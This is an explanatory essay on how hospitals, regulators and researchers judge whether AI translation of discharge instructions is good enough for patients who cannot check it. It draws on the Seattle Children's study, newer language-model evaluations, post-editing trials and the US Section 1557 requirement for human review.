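# Who decides that an AI system is good enough when the people it serves cannot check its output

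## Why the people most affected often cannot judge the output

Hospitals, courts, city governments and benefits programmes use artificial intelligence (AI) to translate documents, draft text and answer questions for the public. Many of the people who act on that text cannot check it. Suppose a doctor writes a discharge sheet, the instructions a patient takes home from hospital, in English for a patient who reads only Vietnamese. The sheet lists the diagnosis, the medicines, the follow-up appointment and the symptoms that should bring the patient back. The hospital translates it by machine translation, meaning software without a human translator, because somebody has decided that the software is good enough. Neither the doctor nor the patient can read both languages, so neither can tell whether the two texts match.

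Several parties are involved in that decision. A developer builds the system. A deployer, here the hospital, puts it into use. A reviewer, such as a professional translator, checks individual outputs, and a regulator sets and enforces rules. The affected person is anyone whose health, rights or income depends on the output, whether or not they use the system themselves. The others must judge fitness for purpose on that person's behalf, meaning whether the system does a stated task, for stated people and conditions, well enough to use. The division of labour is often unclear in practice. Briva-Iglesias (2026) warns in *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare*, a review of recent studies, that efficiency gains can hide errors and shift responsibility among clinicians, translators, interpreters and health systems.

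A language barrier stops the Vietnamese-speaking patient from judging the output. A tenant who asks a chatbot about an eviction notice may easily understand the answer but lack the legal knowledge to tell whether it is right. Other people never see the output. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae, 2026) cites news reports of asylum applications that failed after software turned "I" into "we", so that one applicant looked like several. An applicant whose statement reaches an official only in translation may never see the sentence that caused the refusal. These obstacles need different remedies. A second reader of Vietnamese would help the patient but not the tenant, and the asylum seeker first needs to know that a translation exists. The obstacles can also combine. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat,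 Asscher and colleagues, 2025) notes that when translation is a hidden step in a larger piece of software, users may not realise that it took place.

### Fluent text is weak evidence

Readers who cannot check the content of a translation still notice how it reads. Translation researchers distinguish fluency, how well formed the text is in its own language, from adequacy, how much of the original meaning it keeps. In the pilot survey *Fluency Over Adequacy*, Martindale and Carpuat (2018) showed people several good machine translations of news, followed by one that was good, clumsy, or smooth but wrong in meaning, depending on the group. After rating each translation, participants saw a human version and could revise their trust. They reacted strongly to the clumsy translation and much less to the misleading one, even though the human version had just revealed the mistake. The pilot had only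 89 usable responses, and the comparison relied on a single passage.

A later study with more people points the same way and suggests a reason. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, gave 452 visitors to a Washington museum short Spanish messages with English translations and asked them to pick the photograph that matched. In one message, a woman said she had stepped on letters in many languages. The faulty translation said she had written them, which matched a photograph of a wall of sticky notes instead of the correct one of a decorated floor. Visitors with strong Spanish spotted errors of every kind. Visitors with no Spanish spotted none, not even awkward English that other English speakers had caught in a preliminary check, and misleading translations made them choose the wrong picture more often. Xiao and colleagues conclude that these visitors relied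 on the translation more because they had no strategy for assessing it than because they felt sure it was right. Only 36 participants had strong Spanish and the task was only a game, so the size of the gap may differ in a hospital, but patients there who don't know the other language face the same problem.

Seeing the original next to a translation may not be enough for readers to judge the translation when the text is difficult. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, tested this with 306 participants, who saw either a version that a language model had written for easy reading or one that researchers had revised to stay closer to the source. Participants rated the closer version higher for simple stories but showed no reliable preference for difficult literary and philosophical prose, even though an audit had found that the closer version kept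 more of the content in both cases. Mao and colleagues observe that language models now routinely write smoothly, so fluency may no longer separate a good translation from a poor one.

A London study tested material more like the discharge sheet. In *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent*, Hibbs, Nizam and colleagues (2026) randomly gave Bengali-reading adults one of two translations of a booklet about treatment for myeloma, a blood cancer. One was a professional translation and the other was Google Translate output that no human had checked. Independent assessors found 11 errors in the machine version that changed the meaning completely or left the text unusable, against one in the professional version. Where the English said the medicine would help kill as many myeloma cells as possible, the machine version read as an instruction to the patient to kill them.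 Yet readers of the two booklets did not differ significantly in how clear they found the language.

Quality estimation software can score a translation without a correct version to compare it with, but a good score can mislead too. Mohammed and colleagues had four fairly small language models translate 360 short English texts, each about one person, into Arabic, Russian and Romanian, and asked native speakers how many people each translation described. EuroLLM 22B's quality scores matched or beat those of the other models, and readers of its translations got the count right 77 to 81% of the time. Gemma 3 12B scored slightly lower on quality, but its readers got the count right 87 to 89% of the time. Readers who don't know the language also cannot check whether the score is right, as one participant who didn't know Spanish complained in *Should I Share this Translation?* (2025).

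### Credence goods and the substitutes for a buyer's judgment

Economists call something a credence good if buyers cannot judge its quality even after using it. Darby and Karni introduced the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), adding to an older classification of search goods, such as clothing, which a shopper can inspect before paying, and experience goods, such as wine, whose quality a buyer learns by consuming them. Car repair is the standard example of a credence good, because the driver can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) surveys the evidence that sellers exploit this, including a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a doctor's relative to undergo one of seven major operations.

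The literature defines credence goods in two ways, and both apply here. In the first, buyers do not know what they need but can observe how well things turned out. The tenant is in this position because she cannot say which legal step her situation calls for. In the second, buyers know what they want but cannot observe whether they got it, as with organic food or the patient who wants an accurate sheet. Translation was a credence good long before AI. Pym, Orrego-Carmona and Torres-Simón (2016), in *Status and technology in the professionalisation of translators*, note that people commonly pay for a translation because they cannot produce one themselves, so they rely on outside signals such as experience, qualifications and accreditation. Swindlers have forged such signals by stealing translators' identities and selling raw machine output under their names.

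A hospital that buys translation software is in much the same position as those clients. The difference is that the patient, who bears the consequences, did not choose the supplier. Something has to stand in for the judgment that neither can make, and the usual substitutes are these:

- **Testing before use.** The developer or deployer has qualified people rate a sample of outputs, and the deployer sets an acceptance threshold, the level of performance at which it will use the system. Testing describes the average output and leaves open whether today's sheet is right.
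- **Professional review.** A translator, lawyer or doctor checks each output before anyone acts on it. This can catch the error on today's sheet, at a price in money and time.
- **Licensing or regulation.** The state decides who may offer the service and under what conditions, as it does with doctors.
- **Notice and consent.** The deployer tells affected people about the system and may let them refuse it, which hands part of the judgment back to them.
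- **Audit or compensation afterwards.** Someone examines past outputs, or whoever caused a loss pays for it. A warranty on a repair works this way.

Experimental evidence gives some reason to prefer binding obligations to market pressure. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) reports an experiment in which 936 participants traded as buyers and sellers under 16 combinations of rules. Sellers knew whether a buyer needed the expensive or the cheap version of a service, and buyers did not. Letting buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before made little difference. Competition lowered prices but did not make the market more efficient as long as sellers could still supply too little. Liability, a rule that sellers must supply a sufficient quality, had the largest effect. It worked perfectly in the laboratory because the software made insufficient service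 impossible. Outside the laboratory, courts act late, and only for people who discover that something went wrong. A patient who takes the wrong dose because of a mistranslation may never learn that the translation caused the harm.

### Notice, choice and informed consent

People often confuse notice, choice and informed consent. A deployer gives notice when it tells people that AI was involved, without asking their permission. Choice requires a real alternative, such as a human translation for anyone who asks. Informed consent is stricter still, because a person must give permission voluntarily, after someone has explained the proposal and the alternatives, and must have understood the explanation. A line at the foot of an AI-translated discharge sheet can give notice if it is in a language the patient reads, but it offers no choice if the only other sheet is in English.

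Understanding is the hardest part of consent to secure. Hibbs and colleagues also staged consent consultations for cancer treatment with 91 of their volunteers. Each consultation included a doctor and a professional interpreter. The treatment could prolong life but not cure the disease. Afterwards, 35% of those who received the usual English consent form understood this, compared with 60% of those whose form had Bengali alongside the English. The volunteers were healthy people imagining a sick friend or relative, and real patients might listen differently. Still, two in five of those with the better form did not grasp the main point, even with a doctor and an interpreter present. Consent to a translation system would also require patients to weigh an error rate.

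### From one sentence to a whole sheet

Testers often report the share of sentences that a system translates correctly, but the patient depends on the whole sheet. If each sentence is correct with probability *p*, and errors in different sentences are independent, a sheet of *n* sentences contains at least one error with probability 1 − *p*ⁿ. At 98% accuracy, a 20-sentence sheet has about a 33% chance of containing at least one error.

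| Accuracy per sentence | Chance of an error in 6 sentences | Chance of an error in 20 sentences | Average errors in 20 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 11% | 33% | 0.4 |
| 92% | 39% | 81% | 1.6 |
| 81% | 72% | 99% | 3.8 |

The lower two rates come from an earlier study of Google Translate in Spanish and Chinese, according to *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026). Wu and colleagues tested instructions that were five to seven sentences long, which is why there is a six-sentence column. To keep the chance of any error on a 20-sentence sheet below 5%, a system would need about 99.74% accuracy per sentence, or roughly one mistake in 390 sentences.

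The errors are probably not independent, because software that misreads an abbreviation once may misread it throughout the sheet. When errors cluster like this, the average number per sheet stays the same, but they fall on fewer sheets. If every sheet were either entirely right or entirely wrong, 98% accuracy would mean that 2% of sheets were useless and the rest had no errors. The calculation also counts a stiff phrase and a missing dose as one error each, so a hospital needs to know how many of the errors could hurt someone.

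### Compared with what?

Whether a one-in-three chance of an error is acceptable depends on what the patient would otherwise receive. Researchers who compare AI translation with a professional translator's work may set a non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall against the existing service that they agree in advance to tolerate. Professionals also make mistakes. The human translation of the myeloma booklet passed its independent assessment with 73 points out of 100.

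But a professional translator may not be available in time. According to *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, hospitals might get a translation within 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional circumstances, but more commonly wait several days. By then the patient is at home and has been taking the medicine, correctly or not. In that case, a fair evaluation would compare an immediate machine translation with a better one that arrives days later.

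Patients often receive no translation at all. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred a language other than English received discharge instructions in that language. Spanish-speaking caregivers interviewed for *Understanding language barriers within patient portals* used translation software or asked their children and relatives to translate medical information. So if a hospital rejects machine translation, patients may use it on their own phones, where no reviewer will see the output.

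Almost any system looks good compared with an untranslated sheet, so this comparison is easy to abuse. It also leaves out the risk that a fluent mistranslation could mislead a patient without her noticing, whereas a patient given a sheet in English knows she hasn't understood it and can look for help. Briva-Iglesias argues that it is often more useful to compare whole ways of working, such as raw machine output and post-editing, in which a human translator corrects the machine's version before anyone uses it.

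The choice of outcome to measure matters as much as the choice of alternative to compare against. Assessors counted far fewer errors in the professional myeloma booklet than in the machine version. But when Hibbs and colleagues tested whether readers had understood the aim of the treatment, the results were about the same, with 9 of 60 readers of the professional version understanding it and 10 of 61 readers of the machine version.

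## Seattle Children's Hospital tests machine-translated discharge instructions

At Seattle Children's Hospital, families who need their discharge instructions translated typically go home without them, and the hospital mails the translation later. In *Seattle Children’s Hospital may soon pilot AI language translation* (Catherman, 2024), Casey Lion, a paediatrician and researcher there, says that by the time the translation arrives days later, families have "already gotten through the scariest, most critical period". The hospital hoped software could eliminate this delay. It had built a translation tool into its own data system to keep patient records away from outside companies, and had created an ethics board to monitor its use of AI. Lion hoped for a pilot with real patients within a year, with human translators still checking the results.

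Melissa Martos and ten colleagues, including Lion, measured the software's accuracy and published the results in September 2025 as *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*. It is one of the few studies to compare machine and professional translations of instructions a hospital had actually issued.

### Choosing the software

The hospital considered two Microsoft products. Azure AI Translator is a neural machine translation model, built specifically for translation. Azure OpenAI gives access to a general-purpose large language model that can also translate. Language services staff tried both on two discharge instructions for each of the hospital's four most common languages after English: Spanish, Vietnamese, Simplified Chinese and Somali. They preferred Azure AI Translator. So did the informatics leaders who would have to introduce the software,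 because they feared that a language model might hallucinate, or write fluent text with no basis in the original.

Two sheets per language is very little evidence for such a choice. The choice also limits how useful the study is to other hospitals, because Martos and colleagues then tested only the translation model, not the language model the staff had rejected.

The team then tried to improve the software by "enriching" it with 1,917 Spanish, 433 Vietnamese and 216 Chinese documents that the hospital's own translators had produced. Microsoft did not offer the option for Somali. Bilingual staff compared the standard and enriched translations, again on two sheets per language, without knowing which was which. They found that only the Vietnamese had improved, so the team used the enriched model for Vietnamese and the standard one for the other three languages.

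### Thirty-four sheets

Martos and colleagues selected 34 sheets of discharge instructions, issued between May 2023 and May 2024, that covered a range of diagnoses. They left out standard sections such as contact details. The sheets had a median length of 243 words, and the longest had 1,177. The software and a commercial vendor's professional translators each translated all 34 sheets into all four languages.

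The researchers divided the sheets into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words. For each language, two other professional translators scored every section for fluency, adequacy, meaning and error severity, from 1 to 5, with 5 the best score on every scale. The meaning score measured whether the translation kept the substance and connotations of the original, and the error severity score covered how far any mistake could affect the patient's care.

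The raters saw the English text but not who or what had translated it. The same person always scored both versions of a given sheet, so a rater's strictness applied to both. Blinding was probably imperfect, because clumsy phrasing can reveal that software produced a translation, and a rater who guessed this correctly might have given that version a lower score.

### What a margin of 0.2 allows

The study set a non-inferiority margin of 0.2 points. For each scale, the researchers subtracted the software's average score from the professionals' average and calculated a 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance variation in which sections happened to be in the sample. The software passed only if the whole interval lay below 0.2. In Spanish it passed on two scales out of four:

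| Scale (Spanish) | Average shortfall of the software | 95% confidence interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.38 | 0.23 to 0.53 | Fails |
| Adequacy | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.19 | Passes |
| Meaning | 0.08 | −0.04 to 0.20 | Fails |
| Error severity | 0.03 | −0.09 to 0.14 | Passes |

Adequacy and meaning had the same average shortfall, but meaning failed because its scores varied more from section to section, which widened its interval enough to reach 0.20. Changing one section's score by one point would shift the average by 1/148, or about 0.007, so two or three such changes could have reversed either verdict.

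Martos and colleagues treat any interval that reaches 0.2 as a sign of inferiority, and they describe the Spanish output as inferior in meaning. That result would more usually be considered inconclusive, because the true difference could lie anywhere from slightly in the software's favour to just at the margin. But the whole interval for fluency lies above 0.2, so the software's Spanish did read worse than the professionals' by more than the researchers were prepared to tolerate.

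The researchers and the hospital's language services staff chose 0.2 as the smallest difference they considered clinically meaningful. The researchers do not mention families taking part in that decision. But in their discussion, they warn against assuming how families weigh quality against speed, and they call for patient and family input at every stage of introducing AI.

That input could have changed the test, because setting a margin for an average score involves judging which errors matter. A shortfall of 0.2 could mean that one section in five is a single point worse. But suppose the software matched the professionals on 145 sections and fell from the best severity score to the worst, "harms patient", on the other three. The average shortfall would be only 0.08 and the interval would reach about 0.17, so the software would pass. With a fourth such section it would fail. Translation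 staff can explain better than most parents what a one-point drop looks like on the page, but it isn't obvious that they should decide how many dangerous sections are acceptable when the average is good.

### Errors that could affect care

In the other three languages, the software failed on every scale and would have failed with any margin near 0.2. The average shortfalls ranged from about half a point to almost a full point in Chinese and Vietnamese. In Somali, they were around two points on a 5-point scale.

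Martos and colleagues also counted errors directly. They called an error clinically impactful if it could harm the patient, impair care or delay it. Two paediatricians decided the cases the translators were unsure about.

| Language | Sections with such an error: software | Sections: professionals | Whole sheets with such an error: software | Whole sheets: professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
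| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

Some of the mistakes in the study were more likely to puzzle readers than mislead them, such as "changes in sensation" after surgery becoming "changes in poetry". Others could cause harm. In one sheet, an instruction for parents to check the position of a child's nasogastric tube, which carries food through the nose to the stomach, before each feeding became an instruction to check the test tube. Another translation left out an instruction to take rescue medicine.

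In the Spanish row, the professional and machine translations each had ten sections with a clinically impactful error. The professionals' ten sections were on four sheets and the software's were on eight, so twice as many families would have received a faulty sheet from the software. With only 34 sheets, chance could easily account for that difference.

If the raters are right, three in five professionally translated Chinese sheets and more than a third of the Vietnamese ones contained a mistake that could at least delay a child's care. Strict marking may explain some of this, since different people rated each language and the lowest grade of clinically impactful error includes a garbled phrase in a list of symptoms. Even so, a hospital that only requires software to match its translators is accepting their error rate, which it may never have measured. Federal rules also require human review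 of machine translations of important medical texts, but a qualified translator who makes clinically impactful errors in 7 to 20% of sections when working from scratch will presumably miss some when checking a machine's draft.

Even so, almost every section the software translated into Somali contained an error that could matter. Professional translators made about as many errors in Somali as in Vietnamese, so the language itself was not too hard to translate well.

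### Which results newer models have overtaken

Martos and colleagues note that their results apply only to the model they tested. Later studies mostly test language models, which Seattle's staff rejected, and the results in Spanish are very good. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions by a Large Language Model*, Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 Anthropic model, translate 100 instructions that doctors at a Boston hospital had written for emergency patients. Two Spanish-speaking physicians and two certified medical interpreters scored the translations on a 5-point scale, with 3 or lower in any category meaning unfit for clinical use. Average scores ranged from 4.8 to 5.0. One reviewer gave one translation a 3 because of the word chosen for "concussion", but a second review found the word acceptable. The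 100 translations did not support the fear of hallucination, though that fear was reasonable. The study had no professional translations for comparison, and the researchers had first refined their prompt on batches of similar instructions, which a busy doctor using a chatbot would not do.

Seattle's narrow failure in Spanish therefore no longer reflects what good software can do. Results for Chinese have improved but are less settled. Kong, Fernandez and colleagues found in *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation of patient-specific discharge instructions* that ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate each translated at least 90% of sentences correctly in Spanish and Chinese. Both did less well in Russian, and ChatGPT-4 was generally the better of the two. They put the potential for clinical harm at 6% or less. If each sentence has a 90% chance of being correct and errors are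 independent, a 20-sentence sheet has an 88% chance of containing at least one mistake, so the low rate of harm is the reassuring part of this result.

The emergency department study by Wu and colleagues found nothing harmful in the Vietnamese translations by ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate, using the versions open to the public in September 2024. That is encouraging next to Seattle's 41%, but the test covered only four short instructions, written for the study, and one translator judged them all. The same study appears to be the first to test discharge instructions in Albanian. The Albanian reviewer found potential harm in two of the four sheets from Copilot and two of the four from Google Translate. In a sheet about bleeding in pregnancy, Google Translate translated "dates" as appointments. None of ChatGPT-4's sheets was rated harmful, although it left "fetal" out of "fetal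 heart rate" in the same sheet and mistranslated a diagnosis in another. Another reviewer might have judged those errors more severely.

A retest matters most for Somali, where results so far have been poor. Researchers at Boston Children's Hospital tested OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, and it received some of its worst ratings in Somali. Jue, an emergency physician at Seattle's Harborview Medical Center, asked the hospital's translators to put machine output back into English without seeing the original (Jue 2026). They found nonsense phrases and invented words from both ChatGPT and Google Translate in Somali, Amharic and Tigrinya. Jue calls the experiment small and doesn't say which versions were tested, so it is hard to say how far the findings apply to the best current models.

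Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*, give the fullest account of translation errors in Amharic and Tigrinya, which are spoken mainly in Ethiopia and Eritrea. They ran 500 sentences per language through Google Translate, and a physician who speaks both languages verified the ratings of the translations. Half of the sentences came from discharge summaries at a Boston hospital. In Tigrinya, "antibiotics" consistently became "insecticide", so one patient would have read that the hospital was sending her home with insecticide to swallow. In Amharic, a plan to "wean down" a medicine became a plan to cut off breasts. More than 17% of the translations of clinical communication posed a high clinical risk. An ordinary discharge sheet would probably do better than that figure suggests, because Nigatu and colleagues deliberately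 chose sentences full of medical terms and included many that were badly garbled in a trial run. The consistent errors are still worrying because they would recur on every sheet that used the same word.

### Scores from software and ratings from people

Human raters are slow, expensive and, for some languages, hard to find, so researchers have mostly used automated tests on the newest models. In *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation*, Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2, all released in 2025. The models translated 22 public leaflets about vaccines and cancer into eight languages and back into English. Software then compared the returned text with the original and gave it a similarity score between 0 and 1. All four models averaged above 0.92. Haitian Creole scored 0.955 and Tagalog 0.950,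 against 0.954 for Spanish, so the study did not find the large gap between common and less common languages that earlier studies had found.

This is the best evidence that newer models have improved in languages with little training text, but it should be treated with caution. Professional translations that went through the same procedure scored between 0.92 and 0.94, no better than most of the models and below Claude's 0.987. The models may really have been better, or the measure may give higher scores to literal translations, which match the original more closely when translated back into English than versions reworded for local readers. The leaflets are public and may have been in the models' training data, though shuffling the sentences made no significant difference in most cases. They are also carefully edited, unlike a doctor's hurried notes, and the eight languages tested did not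 include Somali.

A translation can also get a high similarity score despite containing the errors that matter most to a patient. *Researchers Examine Safety Risks in AI-Generated Translation of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Lammert, 2026) reports on a University of Colorado study that compared several automated scores with clinicians' reviews of Spanish translations. The scores were often high where clinicians found problems with accuracy or fluency. They often did not reflect wrong medication instructions, missing warnings about when to return to hospital, or errors of negation or urgency. For example, Yanjun Gao, one of the researchers, notes that "do not take with food" can still score acceptably when the correct version is "take with food", because the two share most of their words.

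Anyaegbuna and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may miss an invented dose or a reversed instruction, and that their data cannot justify relaxing human review of critical medical documents. The 2025 models did well enough to justify repeating the Seattle test with them, but so far their results are only weak evidence that the test is unnecessary. For Somali, the repeat would have to start from scratch, because the only clearly dated results with human raters are for older systems.

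### Post-editing

A hospital can have a translator correct the software's draft when it is good but not good enough to use alone. Brewster, Tse and colleagues tested this in 2025 in *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation*, using 20 texts from Boston Children's Hospital, averaging 75 words, in six languages. Each text had three translations: GPT-4o's unaided version, that version edited by a professional, and one written from scratch by a different professional.

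The 42 raters were translators, clinicians and 14 family caregivers, whom the researchers found with the help of the hospital's family advisory committee. Caregivers scored meaning, severity and overall quality, which gave families some say in the evaluation, as they had not had in Seattle. But caregivers had to read English well to take part, which most of the affected families cannot do, and two or three caregivers per language could hardly represent everyone who would receive a sheet.

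Unaided, GPT-4o did about as well as the professionals in Spanish and, to the researchers' surprise, Bengali. It did worse in Arabic and Chinese and much worse in Armenian and Somali. Post-editing removed most of the gap. In Armenian, overall quality rose from 2.4 to 3.9, above the 3.6 that the professional version received. Across all languages, raters preferred the post-edited version 47% of the time and the fully professional one 28% of the time. Post-editing was also quicker:

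| Language | Minutes to post-edit | Minutes to translate from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 3.5 | 18.0 |
| Armenian | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Bengali | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| Chinese | 7.4 | 18.8 |
| Somali | 3.9 | 21.0 |
| Spanish | 9.0 | 16.5 |

The Somali draft was among the worst, yet post-editing it took less than four minutes. A bad draft should take a long time to repair, as the Armenian one did. Raters scored the edited Somali text lower than the professional version for completeness and fluency, though not for meaning or overall quality. The post-editor may have trusted the draft too much and let errors stand, or may just work fast. Twenty short texts are too few to tell which, but the pattern suggests that a hospital should check the quality of post-edited sheets in each language and be wary of treating speed as proof of success.

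Raters also agreed only moderately in every language except Armenian. Despite this limitation, post-editing has the best evidence of the methods covered here for languages that the software translates poorly on its own. Brewster and colleagues suggest that fully automatic translation might be acceptable for low-risk tasks such as scheduling appointments, but only in languages where it meets a rigorous standard.

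### The case for using it now

Hospitals have known about the shortage of translated instructions for years. In *Translating Discharge Instructions for Limited English-proficient Families* (2019), Davis, Rosenberg and colleagues surveyed language services contacts at 31 US children's hospitals. About three quarters said their hospital translated discharge instructions. The obstacles they named included uncommon languages, staff who used translation services inconsistently, and translations that took too long to be ready when a child went home. The respondents already agreed that nobody should use machine translation on its own.

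The figure Wu and colleagues cite, that 8% of patients received instructions in their preferred language, comes from *Evaluating the quality and equity of patient hospital discharge instructions* (Austad, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which examined records from 2017 to 2022 at a single hospital in New England. The study sampled 20 patients from each of five language groups, so 8% is not the rate for the hospital's patients as a whole. The rate was 20% for Spanish speakers, 10% for Haitian Creole speakers, 5% each for Cape Verdean Creole and Vietnamese speakers, and zero for the group that combined all other languages. The study also found that, even before translation, these patients received poorer advice than English speakers on when to seek medical help, and neither human nor machine translation can restore a warning that the doctor left out.

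Two New York emergency departments did better. Jiang, Sats and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the gaps*, observed 175 discharges there in 2023 and 2024 and found that roughly half of the patients who preferred a language other than English received discharge papers in that language. The national figure is unknown, but on either estimate many patients get nothing they can read.

*Caregiver and Pediatric Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence for Language Services* (Ficerai-Garland, Groves and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 caregivers, who used 11 languages between them, and 22 clinicians. One Spanish-speaking parent described photographing a daughter's medicine instructions and relying on Google Translate to learn how often to give the dose. Some clinicians also used Google Translate for written material.

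The case for using machine translation at discharge is strong for Spanish. Seattle's older software made clinically impactful errors in no more sections than the professionals did, newer models appear better, and parents would have the sheet on the day they need it. A professional could check it afterwards, and the hospital could telephone if something was wrong. For Somali, the Seattle results are evidence against using it. A sheet with errors in nine sections out of ten could leave a family worse off than one in English, and delivering it quickly would only make the harm start sooner. Chinese and Vietnamese fall between Spanish and Somali, and the decision for those languages should wait for a proper test of the model the hospital intends to use.

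Hospitals could also save time without software. In the Boston study, a professional needed about 17 minutes to translate a short text from scratch, excluding administration and time in the queue. If families wait days for 17 minutes of work, most of the delay must come from somewhere else. The Society of Hospital Medicine's *An Interprofessional Quality Improvement Approach to Increasing Language Concordant Discharge Instructions* describes a survey of 46 hospital doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, which found that the main barriers included low awareness of the hospital's own translation service, slow turnaround and last-minute changes to the instructions. Post-editing saves around ten minutes per text, but a family would get the sheet before leaving only if the hospital also had a translator on call and the doctor finished writing in time.

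Hospitals can also have templates translated in advance. Of the 34 sheets in the Seattle study, 27 consisted entirely of standard text that doctors reuse. A hospital can pay once for a careful professional translation of such text and a check by a second translator, then hand it out immediately for years. Machine translation would then be needed only for the personalised text, which is shorter but harder to translate. Jue also recommends having an interpreter go through the English sheet with the family by phone or video before they leave, which requires no new technology. The family can ask questions, but they have nothing in their own language to consult at home unless the hospital also orders a written translation.

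Families seem willing to accept machine translation under some conditions. All 20 Spanish-speaking caregivers interviewed for *Understanding language barriers within patient portals* wanted their children's online records translated, and several asked for a button that would do it immediately. The caregivers who spoke to Ficerai-Garland and colleagues were also open to AI but wanted someone to validate it first. A Mandarin-speaking caregiver proposed comparing Google Translate with another version, adding, "I cannot tell whether it's accurate or not." Participants also worried that hospitals would use AI as a reason to cut interpreters. Lion told Catherman that if the software cannot serve every language well, hospitals must keep paying for the low-tech services that can.

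## The US rule that a qualified translator must check machine translations

A US hospital may not normally send a family home with a machine-translated discharge sheet that no qualified translator has checked, even if the software did well in a test. The restriction comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform law, which bans discrimination, including by national origin, in health programmes that receive federal money. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applies the ban to language because a person's lack of English is often tied to national origin. People who don't read, write, speak or understand English well enough to use a service in it are legally described as having limited English proficiency. KFF's *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026) reports that there were about 28.5 million such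 people in the US in 2024.

HHS published its current rules under Section 1557 in May 2024, and they took effect that July. The provision on machine translation, 45 CFR 92.201(c)(3), is a single sentence in the section that the government's online code of regulations titles *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*. A qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any of these situations:

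- The original text is critical to the person's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The original contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

A provider can skip review only when none of the triggers applies. *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a non-binding letter from HHS to providers, makes this less clear. It lists the opposite conditions (the text is not critical, accuracy is not essential, the language is not complex) but joins them with "or", so a hurried reader could conclude that plain wording alone exempts a text from review. The regulation does not allow that, but it doesn't define "critical" or "essential".

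### Who is covered, and who counts as qualified

Youdelman and de Kervor of the National Health Law Program, an advocacy group, write in *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557* (2025) that the rule covers virtually everyone operating in the US health system, including hospitals, clinics, nursing homes, insurers and public health departments. A company that only sells translation software to a hospital has no duty under the rule unless it receives federal health money itself. The hospital is responsible even when it hires an outside translator.

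A qualified translator must have demonstrated proficiency in written English and the other language. They must also translate accurately and impartially, know the necessary specialist vocabulary, and follow professional ethics, including confidentiality. HHS warns in its letter that an employee's claim to know a language is not enough. But the definition requires no licence, examination or certificate, so the provider also decides what counts as demonstrated proficiency.

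The rule's definition of a qualified translator suits the job of translating better than the job of checking a translation. A good translator may still be poor at finding a missing "not" in forty lines of fluent text, and the definition does not require that skill.

### The evidence from 2022

HHS proposed the review requirement in *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (August 2022). It conceded that machine translation had become more accurate but argued that errors could still have serious consequences. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several states received complaints from people who could not book vaccinations on machine-translated websites or found the translations confusing. HHS also cited a literature review reporting that every study it covered found error rates "unacceptable for actual deployment in health settings", whatever the language or type of software.

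Much of this research was already old. *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*, an article in the trade publication Slator, goes through the sources. They include a 2013 paper and a 2018 review of 18 studies from 2006 to 2016. The review compared rule-based systems, built on hand-written grammar and dictionaries, with statistical systems, which learned from past translations. Neural systems had largely replaced both by the time HHS wrote its proposal, and large language models have since overtaken many neural systems. The article also describes a 2020 analysis of published research that found no case in which machine translation was the documented cause of bad medical advice or other serious harm. That is only mildly reassuring, because patients may never trace such harm to the translation.

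A 2021 study of Google Translate in Chinese is less out of date. It found that medical jargon was no longer the main difficulty, and that common words with a special meaning in medicine caused subtle but clinically significant errors. Newer software still makes this kind of mistake. For example, it translated "dates" in a pregnancy sheet as appointments.

So the evidence HHS relied on does not describe current systems, and the claim that error rates are unacceptable in every language is out of date for Spanish, though it may still be right for Somali or Tigrinya. The rule does not distinguish between languages. It also sets no minimum quality for the software, so a hospital may use very poor software if a qualified translator reviews the output, and it must pay for the same review when its software is excellent. One advantage is that HHS does not have to rewrite the rule for every new model.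 But hospitals gain nothing under the rule from testing their software carefully, because a good result cannot reduce the amount of review.

### An appointment reminder, a medication change and a denial of coverage

Suppose a clinic texts a patient the date, time and place of an appointment. Because the wording is simple, the clinic could reasonably decide that nothing in the message triggers the rule's review requirement. But it could be wrong, since a patient who arrives on the wrong day gets no access to care. If the reminder also tells the patient to stop taking a blood thinner beforehand, accuracy is essential. The easy solution is to have a translator approve a template once and let software fill in the date, so that the software translates nothing new. When no review is needed, HHS advises providers in its letter to warn patients that the translation may contain errors.

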